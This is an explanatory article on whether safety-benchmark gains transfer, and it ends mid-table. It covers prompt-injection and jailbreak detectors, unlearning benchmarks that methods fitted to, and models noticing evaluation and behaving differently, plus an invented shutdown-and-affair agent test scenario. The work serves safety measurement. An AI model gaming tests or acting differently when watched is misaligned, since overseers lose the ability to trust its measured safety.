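# Benchmark design features that predict whether AI safety gains will transfer

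## What does it mean for a safety gain to fail to transfer?

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how safely an AI system behaves or how well a safeguard works. In one common kind, the items are requests for help with something harmful, such as fraud, and the score is the share of requests the system complies with. Other benchmarks put an AI agent in a simulated workplace where it could cheat, or test how well a detector separates dangerous inputs from ordinary ones. Developers publish the results with new models, and auditors use them when they advise on deployment. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) also point to benchmarks' growing role in risk-assessment frameworks such as the EU AI Act in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*.

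A method's safety gain is its improvement in benchmark score over a comparison method (the baseline) or an earlier model. Transfer is the extent to which that gain also appears on the target problem, the real safety problem that the benchmark stands in for. Some gains transfer badly, meaning that the score improves by a wide margin while the target problem barely changes. Anyone who reads only the score will then think the system is safer than it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" of this sort between tests before release and behavior in the real world.

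### The benchmark as a stand-in

A capability benchmark can check a sum against the right answer, but a safety benchmark has no equivalent answer for harm. Its designers have to turn an abstract idea of safety into particular prompts or scenarios, then reduce the system's behavior to a number. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 safety benchmarks, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) call the result a "proxy-of-a-proxy". In their example, a toxicity score falls from 0.48 to 0.23, but halving the score does not show that users encounter half as much harm.

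A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Psychologists faced this problem with personality tests long before it arose with language models, since nobody can observe a personality directly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Alignment benchmarks often also measured qualities whose definitions people dispute, such as "harmlessness".

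Construct validity is related to transfer but does not guarantee it. A benchmark might rank today's models correctly but stop doing so once developers train against it, because training can raise the score in ways unrelated to safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this divergence between proxy and target under optimization as a pattern common to benchmark failures and alignment failures, but does not claim a single cause for all of them.

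### The transfer ratio

The simplest way to put a number on transfer is a ratio:

transfer ratio = gain on the target ÷ gain on the benchmark

In an invented example, a new safeguard cuts the failure rate on a benchmark from 30% to 6%, a gain of 24 percentage points. On the target problem, it cuts the failure rate from 20% to 17%, a gain of 3 points. The transfer ratio is 3/24, or 0.125, so an eighth of the gain transferred. A reader who saw only the benchmark results would conclude that the safeguard removes four in five failures, when it removes about one in seven on the target problem.

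A ratio of 1 means the whole gain carried over, 0 means none did, and a negative ratio means the method made the target problem worse. Ratios above 1 also occur.

Both gains have to be in the same units, which is hard to ensure because a percentage point from one benchmark's scorer may not equal a percentage point from another's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five safety benchmarks and scored responses to each one's prompts with the scoring procedures of the others. On ForbiddenQuestions prompts, the benchmark's own scorer marked 97% of responses unsafe. JailbreakBench's stricter scorer, which looks for specific harmful detail, marked about 12% of responses to the same prompts unsafe.

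The ratio of target gain to benchmark gain is also noisy. If the hypothetical target test had 500 items for each method, sampling error alone would leave the true target gain anywhere between about −2 and 8 points, and the ratio anywhere from slightly below zero to about a third. When the benchmark gain is small, the ratio becomes close to meaningless.

Detectors need a different unit. A detector gives every input a score, and its performance is usually summarized by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a positive example outscores a negative one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.0. To estimate the AUC, one takes every pair of a positive and a negative test item and calculates the share that the detector orders correctly, counting each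 tie as half (*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, 2026). If three dangerous inputs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.83.

A detector cannot do well on this measure by calling everything harmless, but the measure can still make a detector look better than it is when dangerous inputs are rare. For example, if one input in a thousand is dangerous, a detector that catches 90% of dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones raises about 55 false alarms for each real catch.

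### Three outcomes that people confuse

Developers divide their data into three sets. Training data shape the model, tuning data guide choices such as when to stop training or where to set an alarm threshold, and test data are supposed to be used only at the end. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that anything goes on the training set and that the test set ranks the models. The test data usually come from the same source as the rest, but the data a model encounters after release may not. A difference between the data a system was built on and the data it later encounters is called a distribution shift, and the later data are called "out-of-distribution". For example, a model that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays at one hospital may do worse at another with different machines and patients.

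People tend to say that a method's results "did not hold up" on new data, which can mean at least three different things.

Scores may drop on a new test set while the methods keep their order. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Every model did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking barely changed. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and an older network, VGG, fell from 93.0% to 84.9%. The newer model's lead grew from 5.4 points to 10.6, a transfer ratio of about 2.

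The ranking of methods or models can also change between the benchmark and the target. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked 13 open models under different combinations of prompts and scorers. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but those in the middle shifted, and the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine places. If method A beats method B on the benchmark but loses to it on the target, the transfer ratio of A's gain over B is negative, even though both may be better than doing nothing.

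Finally, the gain may disappear, so that the method does no better on the target than the baseline. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a case at Anthropic in which training on scenarios resembling a test lowered the measured rate of misconduct but did not lower misalignment on held-out audit metrics.

Which of these matters depends on what someone wants to know. A company deciding whether a model is safe enough to release cares about the level of failures, so a drop in scores is bad news even if the ranking holds. A researcher choosing between two defenses cares about how they rank. Whether a gain transfers is a narrower question than either, and a large fall in scores is not evidence against transfer. *Are We Learning Yet?*, by Liao, Taori and colleagues, similarly defines "algorithm transfer" by a method's performance relative to baselines on each problem,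 rather than by its raw scores.

### What can stand in for the target

Nobody can watch every future use of a system, so the safety gain in actual use also has to be estimated. Four kinds of evidence can supply that estimate.

The easiest way to test for transfer is to run a finished method on a dataset its builders never used. But the second dataset is also only a proxy, and it may share the original's flaws or simply be harder. Recht and colleagues could match the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images from their pool of candidates, which suggests that small choices in data cleaning can greatly affect measured accuracy.

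For defenses, the better evidence comes from adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimizes against the defense being tested. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call tests without them "of very limited utility" in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. One successful attack within the stated rules disproves a claim of security, but a failed attack doesn't prove it, because the attackers may have missed something or given up early.

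Broader audits cover more kinds of behavior than a single benchmark does. In an automated audit, one AI model plays out many scenarios with the model under test, and another judges the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) is an open-source tool for this. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) notes that the scenarios can be contrived, since the auditor has to invent an environment from scratch. These audits also assume that a model behaves in simulation as it would in use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a technique that raised one measure of realism from 10% to 26% in audits of Claude Sonnet 4.6, but a model still has plenty of opportunity to notice the test.

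Failure rates in deployment come closest to the target, but they are available only after release and are themselves measured with error. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had to rely on AI graders and a filtered slice of ChatGPT traffic. Checking benchmark results against deployment data also remains uncommon. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counted 40 core benchmarks by early 2026 and found none whose results had been validated against incident data from deployment.

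### Why safety is a hard case

These problems affect benchmarks in general, but they are worse for safety, partly because the failures that matter most are rare. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a model that produces no harmful output on a test of 520 prompts. A model that does harm once in 1,000 requests would pass such a test about 59% of the time, and a model that does harm half as often would pass about 77% of the time. A clean result therefore barely distinguishes the two, and someone who initially thought them equally likely should still see about a 44% chance that the model is the more dangerous one. The test is much more informative about common failures. If the rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same clean result would lower that chance from 50% to about 7%.

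Benchmark designers can get around the problem by choosing prompts that often provoke failures. But the test then covers an unusual subset of what users do, and a method may improve behavior on that subset and little else.

Averages can also mislead when the worst case matters most. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure, so the system would almost certainly get the same score as one that never fails. But an attacker would search for an input that causes a failure rather than sample at random.

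Attackers can also study a filter and rewrite their requests to get past it, whereas the photographs in an image benchmark stay the same after a classifier learns to recognize them. The tested model may change too. Williams and colleagues observe that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently. A benchmark score may then accurately measure behavior on the test but poorly predict behavior outside it.

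### Six warning signs

A warning sign is a feature of a benchmark's design that people suspect makes transfer less likely, and that is visible before any result is known. This link is not established. Liao and colleagues, who drew on 107 papers from across machine learning, found several of the features below in one field after another. But they also found that researchers had reused some popular test sets for a decade with little or no overfitting, contrary to what textbooks would suggest. The table shows how each feature could inflate a gain.

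| Warning sign | How it could inflate a gain |
|---|---|
| A single fixed pair of datasets, one ordinary and one shifted | The method can exploit quirks that happen to separate those two datasets and no others. |
| No held-out shift families (whole kinds of data, such as one source or attack type, kept for testing only) | Every test item resembles data the builders already had, so failures on new kinds of data never show up. |
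| Tuning on test-like data | Developers choose settings that suit the test, and the score improves more than it would on unfamiliar data. |
| Adversaries that do not adapt | The defense has to stop only a list of attacks that existed before it did. |
| Answers that surface cues give away, such as length or negation | The system can score well from wording or format without the skill under test. |
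| Weak baselines | A poor or badly tuned comparison method makes an ordinary result look like progress. |

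## What does testing on one pair of datasets hide?

A detector that has to separate dataset A from dataset B can learn any difference between them. Suppose a company builds a filter for malicious prompts, taking its malicious examples from a collection of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) and its harmless ones from an archive of office emails. The filter might learn what an attack looks like, or it might learn that emails open with a greeting and end with a signature, while jailbreaks run long and ask the model to play a role. Either filter would get an excellent score on this pair of datasets, so the score would not show which one the company had built. The filter that had learned about greetings and signatures would miss an attack that arrived by email.

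Holding back some examples for testing does not solve the problem. Fresh emails from the same archive also have greetings and signatures, so the filter passes the test for the same reason it did well in training. Such a test only rules out that the filter memorized individual prompts. To find out whether the filter recognizes attacks in general, the company would have to test it on a source it has never seen, which a benchmark built on one fixed pair does not have. A benchmark with a dozen sources but no held-out shift families inflates scores in much the same way as a single fixed pair, because every source appears in both the training and the test data.

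### Adding a third dataset

Much of the evidence comes from out-of-distribution detection for images. An out-of-distribution detector should flag inputs that look nothing like a model's training data, so that nobody relies on the model's guess about them. In the late 2010s, researchers usually tested these detectors on two datasets, one ordinary and one of outliers. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, added a third. Their procedure, OD-test, has three steps:

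1. Fit the method to a source dataset, such as CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. For many methods this means training an image classifier whose confidence later serves as the detection score.
2. Use a second dataset, made up of outliers, to settle whatever the method leaves open. A method that flags an image when the classifier's confidence is low has only a threshold to settle.
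3. Test the finished detector on new images from the source dataset and an equal number from a third dataset, which the detector has never seen.

The researchers used seven image datasets and two kinds of random noise, and ran the procedure on every compatible combination. That gave 308 three-dataset evaluations for each method, compared with 46 two-dataset evaluations.

Shafaei and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to tell the source from the outliers, a test on which guessing gets 50%. The network was nearly perfect on pairs of datasets, but its accuracy averaged 68% when the outliers came from a third dataset. Its gain over guessing fell from almost 50 points to 18, a transfer ratio of a little under 0.4. In general, the two-dataset tests overestimated a method more when it had more freedom to fit the outliers. That makes sense, since a neural network can store far more about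 a dataset than a single threshold can.

More specialized methods also did poorly, with average accuracies between 60% and 78% on the larger and more varied images. Those figures are now dated, but better detectors showed the same kind of drop in later experiments.

### What a popular pair concealed

For years, one of the most common tests of out-of-distribution detection paired CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) called the choice of such pairs relatively arbitrary and noted that the best detector already had an AUC above 0.995 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

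Scores that high leave little room to tell detectors apart. In *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022), eight of the detectors tested scored between 0.987 and 0.998 at telling CIFAR-10 images from house numbers. When photographs of celebrities' faces replaced the house numbers, the same eight ranged from 0.780 to 0.998, a spread about 20 times as wide, and the detector that had led on house numbers came fifth.

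A popular pair of datasets can overstate how well detectors perform and still rank models roughly correctly. Mukhoti and colleagues generated harder outliers, and every detector did worse on them, but the models that did better on the new outliers also tended to do better on the standard ones.

Image benchmarks have since become more varied. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests each detector on five or six outlier datasets. Some contain near outliers, such as unfamiliar objects photographed in a similar style, and others contain far outliers, such as textures or digits. The benchmark also uses separate outlier categories for training, tuning and testing, which its first version did not do. However, the tuning images still come from the same source as one of the test sets.

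With this wider set of tests, Zhang and colleagues found no consistent winner among 40 methods. One of them, ASH, simplifies a classifier's internal signals before scoring an image. It beat the plain confidence score by 10.5 points of AUC (a point is 0.01) on far outliers for ImageNet, but scored 12.2 points below it on far outliers for CIFAR-10. If ImageNet were the benchmark and CIFAR-10 the target, the transfer ratio would be about −1.2, although the underlying classifier also differed between the two. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared newer zero-shot detectors, which work without training on the source dataset, and the best one still changed from one source to another.

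Zhang and colleagues also added blurred photographs, drawings and other unusual versions of familiar objects to the ordinary test images that a detector should accept, since a drawing of a dog still shows a dog. Most detectors' AUC on near outliers for ImageNet fell by more than 10 points. The detectors seem to have been responding partly to an image's style rather than its subject. A test can't reveal this if its ordinary images all come from one source, because an unusual style then nearly always indicates an outlier.

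### How much of a fitted gain survives

A benchmark with several outlier datasets can still hide the problem if a method can fit to some images from each of them. To measure this effect, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, fitted each detector twice, once on half of the outlier dataset it would be tested on and once on only the other outlier datasets. They tested both versions on the same images, so the difference between the two scores, which they call the inflation, is the benefit of having seen that dataset.

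The comparison score needs no outlier data or tuning. The table gives the average AUC for this score and for a linear detector that uses a classifier's internal features.

| Benchmark | Unfitted score | Fitted, outlier dataset seen | Fitted, outlier dataset unseen | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.891 | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.808 | 0.945 | 0.747 | −0.45 |

About a quarter of the gain remained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector was almost 14 points better than the unfitted score in the usual test but 6 points worse on outliers from an unfamiliar source.

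These results also refine the freedom-to-fit explanation. Lee and Kang gave a detector 13 summary measurements of each image and increased its size from 13 parameters to about 540,000, which added only 1.6 points of inflation. The kind of information the detector received mattered more. Many detectors use the distance between an image and each of the classifier's classes. If the input shows which class is closest, the detector might learn that the outliers in one dataset tend to resemble daisies, for example, which doesn't help it detect outliers from other sources. So the researchers sorted the distances by size, which kept the same numbers but removed the information about which class each belonged to. This reduced the inflation on every network they tried.

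A gain can hold up even when a method is tuned on a single outlier dataset. Researchers often tune one constant on the outlier dataset that OpenOOD sets aside for this purpose, and Lee and Kang found that this did not inflate scores on ImageNet or CIFAR-100. Even tuning the constant on the test dataset itself inflated the score by only 0.5 points on ImageNet and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. A benchmark that provides one outlier dataset for tuning is therefore much riskier for a method that learns thousands of weights from it than for one that tunes a single constant.

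The choice of tuning data can still affect comparisons between detectors. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) tuned several leading detectors on different outlier datasets from OpenOOD, and the scores changed enough to alter the detectors' ranking. They also compared ways of tuning without any outlier dataset. The choice of method made a consistent difference only for detectors with more parameters, which fits the pattern Lee and Kang found. More varied fitting data also reduced the inflation, which fell with each outlier dataset that Lee and Kang added and was still falling when they had used every dataset in the benchmark.

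### Leaving out whole datasets of malicious prompts

The same question applies to the filters that guard language models, which classify prompts instead of photographs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. These include direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. The main detector is a linear classifier applied to a language model's internal activations as the model processes a prompt. Fomin works for Zenity, a company that sells security products, which is a reason for caution about the paper's comparisons with rival filters. It is less of a concern for the main result, which counts against Fomin's own detectors.

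Researchers commonly evaluate such detectors by cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts together, divide them into (say) five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and then rotate until each part has served as the test. Every part contains prompts from every dataset, so the detector never meets an unfamiliar source. Leave-one-dataset-out testing rotates through the datasets instead:

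score on dataset i = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

Here Dᵢ is the dataset left out, f₋ᵢ is a detector trained on all the others, and M is a measure such as accuracy. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical instructions, which left 17 rounds of training and testing.

With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the detector had an AUC of 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. The share of malicious–harmless pairs that it ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8%, a 22-fold increase. Fomin found a gap on all four language models tested in full, from 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B to 16.5 points for Qwen-3.5-2B. On the official test splits that six of the datasets provide, the AUC was still 0.997, because those prompts also came from sources the detector had been trained on.

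How large this drop looks depends on the baseline. Compared with guessing, the detector gained 49.6 points of AUC under cross-validation and 41.2 with datasets left out, a transfer ratio of 0.83, so it had clearly learned something about attacks. In practice, though, people choose between detectors. Published detectors already score above 0.99 on the usual tests, so a new one can improve on them by only a fraction of a point, which is small next to the 8.4 points this detector lost when datasets were left out.

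A detector could score well on these data by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the source determines the label in those 11. In the other six, the detector could always guess the more common label. Based on the dataset sizes and label proportions that Fomin reports, a detector using only the source would be right about 90% of the time.

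The source datasets are also easy to recognize. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Its input was the model's activations, broken down by a sparse autoencoder into many features, few of which are active at once. With the raw activations, it was right 89.1% of the time.

Large drops in accuracy can also occur on datasets that contain both attacks and harmless prompts. Jayavibhav, which is split about evenly between the two, had one of the largest. The detector was 94.5% accurate when it had trained on other prompts from the same dataset and 69.1% accurate when it had not. On SafeGuard, which is also mixed, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%. The ordinary test results alone did not show which dataset would have the larger drop. Good performance with one language model also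 did not carry over to another. The detector caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, with Llama-3.1-8B but none of them with Qwen-3.5-2B.

Some of the fall in the overall AUC may come from how Fomin calculated it. Leaving out each dataset in turn produces 17 detectors, and the overall AUC compares scores from different detectors, although a 0.6 from one might correspond to a 0.3 from another. This can't explain the whole fall, because the AUC was also low within at least one mixed dataset, where a single detector scores every prompt. These AUCs ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of attacks embedded in emails, tables and code.

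Fomin then tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and domain-generalization methods, which are meant to make a model ignore differences between sources. They changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, too little to close the gap. The worst result came from deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one collection of email attacks but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. The signals that identify a source and those that identify an attack seem to overlap, so removing one damages the other.

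It is less certain that these shortcuts cause the gap. When Fomin removed 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, perhaps because other features carried the same information. The left-out datasets may also contain attacks unlike the rest, which would be harder to detect even if the detector used no shortcuts. The 0.996 is too high under either explanation, but the cause matters more for building a better detector, which would require cleaner data if the problem is shortcuts and a wider range of attacks if the problem is unfamiliar attacks.

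### From artificial corruptions to natural shifts

Some systems have to keep working on shifted data rather than flag it. Researchers long measured this kind of robustness in image classifiers by adding noise, blur or simulated fog to a standard test set. These corruptions are easy to produce and control, but a classifier in use will receive photographs that differ from its training data in ways that nobody programmed.

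*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested whether robustness to artificial changes carried over to natural ones. The study ran 204 ImageNet classifiers, 86 of which used a technique meant to improve robustness, through 213 test conditions. The artificial conditions included 38 types of corruption, along with adversarial perturbations, which are tiny pixel changes that an algorithm chooses to mislead the classifier. The natural conditions used unmodified images from other sources, such as video frames, household objects in unusual settings, and ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set from Recht and colleagues.

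A comparison of raw accuracy would have been misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness as the accuracy on shifted images beyond what one would expect from the classifier's ordinary accuracy:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

In this formula, acc₁ is the accuracy of classifier f on the standard test set and acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the shifted accuracy that standard classifiers typically reach for a given acc₁. The researchers estimated it from 78 models without special robustness training. Suppose standard classifiers that score 76% on ImageNet usually score 64% on ImageNetV2. A new classifier that scores 76% and 66% then has an effective robustness of 2 points. One that scores 80% and 68% would have none if standard classifiers that score 80% on ImageNet usually score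 68% on ImageNetV2.

By this measure, many techniques produced real gains on corrupted images, but those gains were a poor predictor of robustness to natural shifts. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial perturbations. Robustness to corruptions therefore accounted for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24 squared). Averaging over many corruptions did not improve the prediction, and no single artificial test consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

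The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which gave a small and uneven benefit. In the best case, a model trained on 300 million extra images cut the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another model trained on the same images showed no effective robustness.

Robustness to artificial changes did carry over in a few cases. Models trained to resist adversarial perturbations had an effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points on two tests that measure errors across nearly identical video frames. But the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, on average, they still did worse on those frames than comparable models without it, by 8.5 and 0.7 points. The results were better on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. A pair of techniques that distort training images in varied ways gained 11.2 points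 of effective robustness there. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points and was 5.7 points more accurate than its counterpart without the training. Robustness probably carried over to ImageNet-R because paintings differ from photographs mostly in texture and surface detail, which artificial distortions also disturb, whereas ImageNetV2 differs from ImageNet in subtler ways that no filter imitates.

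Image models have changed a great deal since 2020, mainly because they now learn from huge collections of web images. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, does well under many natural shifts. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reviews research that traced this to the makeup of the training data rather than its quantity or the captions, but questions whether the shifts in those tests were still new to the model. Earlier researchers had removed training images that closely resembled the test images and found that performance remained good. This may still have left some sketches or paintings in the training data, so the model could have already seen the kind of image being tested.

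Corruption tests have become outdated in a similar way. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that most corruptions in the standard test are no longer out-of-distribution for models trained on web data, which already contain many blurred and badly compressed pictures. Scores on the old tests are close to the maximum. Li and colleagues designed six new distortions to find out whether models had become more robust or had just seen the old ones before. The best models matched or beat the best human observers on the new distortions, which is good evidence of real progress, at least for artificial distortions. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten methods for predicting how well a model will do on shifted data, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. The methods worked for some shifts, such as artificial corruptions, but not for all of the more complex natural ones.

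### When the held-out data are the wrong kind

Holding out whole families of data is clearly better than testing on a single pair, but it works only if the families differ from one another in the way that the target will differ from all of them. With the 38 corruptions, for example, a researcher could hold out fog, train on the other 37 and report that the gain transferred to an unseen family. That result would provide little evidence that the gain transfers to ImageNetV2, because the corruptions all alter existing pictures and ImageNetV2 is a set of new ones.

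Fomin's data show the same limit for prompts. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct requests for harmful content and look alike to the language model. When Fomin left one of them out of the training data, the other was still there to help the filter. Leaving out both cut accuracy on harmful requests from 71.1% to 44.6%. For jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other content, leaving out the entire category instead of one dataset lowered accuracy by a point or less, presumably because the datasets in those categories had little in common. The results for single datasets are the better guide if new attacks will resemble known types, and the results for whole categories are better if someone invents a new type.

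A test can also be too pessimistic. The same detector caught 55.8% of attacks in a collection of multilingual jailbreaks when that collection was new to it. This is a serious weakness for a public chatbot, but it may hardly matter for an internal assistant that handles only English invoices. Fomin notes that if the datasets are unlike real traffic, the test could overestimate or underestimate real performance.

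Greater difficulty doesn't make a dataset a better stand-in either. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because one classifier, a ResNet-50, got them wrong. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but Taori and colleagues found that above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A. The images were hard for one generation of models, and the next generation quickly did better on them without any special robustness technique.

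Confirming that a family is held out is also getting harder. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* identifies a photograph that appears both in Places, a traditional outlier dataset, and in ImageNet, whose images a detector should accept. *ICONIC-444* (2026) warns that pretrained models may have seen images similar to the outliers in common test sets, which would inflate their detection scores. Public collections of attack prompts could easily pose the same problem for language models, whose training data include much of the web.

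The benchmark's designer has to decide how the target is likely to differ and hold out data that differs in the same way. For a filter that will protect an email assistant, it makes sense to hold out all the attacks that arrive inside emails, rather than another set of typed jailbreaks. Even then, the held-out attacks predate the filter, so they were not written to beat it.

Developers who have several kinds of shifted data must also choose whether to test or train on them. Training on outliers can raise the score, but Zhang and colleagues found that it helped mainly when the test outliers resembled those used in training.

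## What happens when a model is trained on data that resembles the test?

Training a model on examples like the ones it failed on a safety test usually raises its score, but may not make it safer. A model can learn about a test in three ways.

A model that has trained on the test items themselves can repeat memorized answers. Developers can check for this by searching the training data for the items' text. The model may instead have trained on new items with the same design. Suppose a test gives an AI agent access to a company's email and lets it discover that the engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. A developer can generate thousands of similar stories with other companies and other secrets, and a text search would find no overlap with the test. Or the model may have learned how people build tests without training on any items, because the web text in its training data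 includes papers and discussions about AI testing. Comparing finished methods on the same test set is a much weaker form of exposure to the test, and years of it did little harm on ImageNet.

### How unlearning benchmarks invited fitting

Some of the clearest cases come from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, such as someone's personal details or information that would help to build a weapon. The best check would be to compare the model with one trained from scratch without that material, but retraining a large language model costs too much. Researchers instead test the model with two sets of questions: a forget set, which covers what it should no longer know, and a retain set, which covers what it should still know. A method does well if accuracy falls on the forget set and stays high on the retain set.

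*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used this design. Two benchmarks, TOFU and WMDP, appeared in 31% of the papers. TOFU has 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. A model learns all of them and then has to forget some of the authors. WMDP has expert-level multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions that test what the model should retain come from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

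Thaker and colleagues changed benchmark questions slightly, in ways an ordinary user might by accident. On TOFU, they combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author in a single prompt. A model that had never seen the first author made up an answer about that author and named the second correctly, which is how a successfully unlearned model should behave. The unlearned models did worse. One method had trained the model to prefer refusals, and another, called ECO, used a classifier to catch forget-set questions. Both tended to refuse the whole prompt, although in one example ECO made the opposite mistake and gave both names. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text, had looked weaker on the retain questions, but its performance hardly changed when the researchers paired the questions.

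The change to WMDP was smaller still. The researchers replaced one wrong answer in each retain question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the material to be forgotten. This should make no difference to someone who knows the right answer, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. But the accuracy of a model treated with RMU, the method WMDP's creators proposed, fell about 28 points, to near chance. RMU scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text, and a single term from the forgotten topic was apparently enough to trigger the scrambling.

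These methods were fitted to a benchmark in which every question belongs entirely to the forget set or the retain set. Thaker and colleagues showed how far such fitting could go with a filter that only searches for names and leaves the model's knowledge of the authors intact. Nearly every TOFU question or answer contains an author's full name, so the filter withheld the response whenever it found the name of a forgotten author. It handled all the retain questions correctly and blocked at least 99.7% of the forget questions, missing only one that gave just a surname.

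On WMDP, the first version of the ECO paper trained its classifier on the benchmark's own questions instead of the documents provided for unlearning. The testing software printed a line naming the topic before each question, and the word "college" appeared only in the topics of harmless questions. When Thaker and colleagues removed that line, the classifier was right 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin flip.

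They also trained a classifier. When trained on WMDP's documents, it did no better than chance at recognizing WMDP's questions. When trained on half of the questions, it worked well enough on the other half to cut accuracy on biology to 31.7%, about the same as RMU's 31.2% on the full set. Holding out some of the questions was a poor safeguard because they all shared the same format. Some other researchers reported success at unlearning from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of harmful and harmless responses, by testing on the same items they had trained on, although the benchmark supplies a separate test set.

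The benchmarks' creators had warned against relying on them too heavily. WMDP's creators wrote that testing on it alone could give "a false sense of model safety". Thaker and colleagues found four papers that tested only on WMDP, and many more that added only one or two benchmarks with similar warnings. They put part of the blame on the warnings, in which the creators called the benchmarks incomplete but did not explain what a good score would establish.

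### Unlearning tests in 2026

Researchers have since built harder tests, but the old ones remain in use. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) still lists TOFU and WMDP among the field's representative benchmarks and argues that their scores show forgetting only for a predefined set of questions. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, describes some newer benchmarks that vary how a question is worded and others that use documents mixing material to forget with material to keep. These changes address two of the 2024 complaints. Rankings still depend on the scoring rule. In one matched comparison on TOFU, leaving privacy out of the combined score reversed a ranking in favor of the GradDiff method.

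In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP by trying to extract the forgotten knowledge with several kinds of jailbreak and by adding safe questions on neighboring topics, such as legitimate microbiology, to see what else the model had lost. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%. For the transfer ratio, the benchmark gain is the fall in accuracy on direct questions, and the target gain is the fall that remains under the most successful jailbreak. Both falls are measured from the original model's score on direct questions.

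| Method | Direct questions | Most successful jailbreak | Safe neighboring questions | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.1% | not tested | 100% | |
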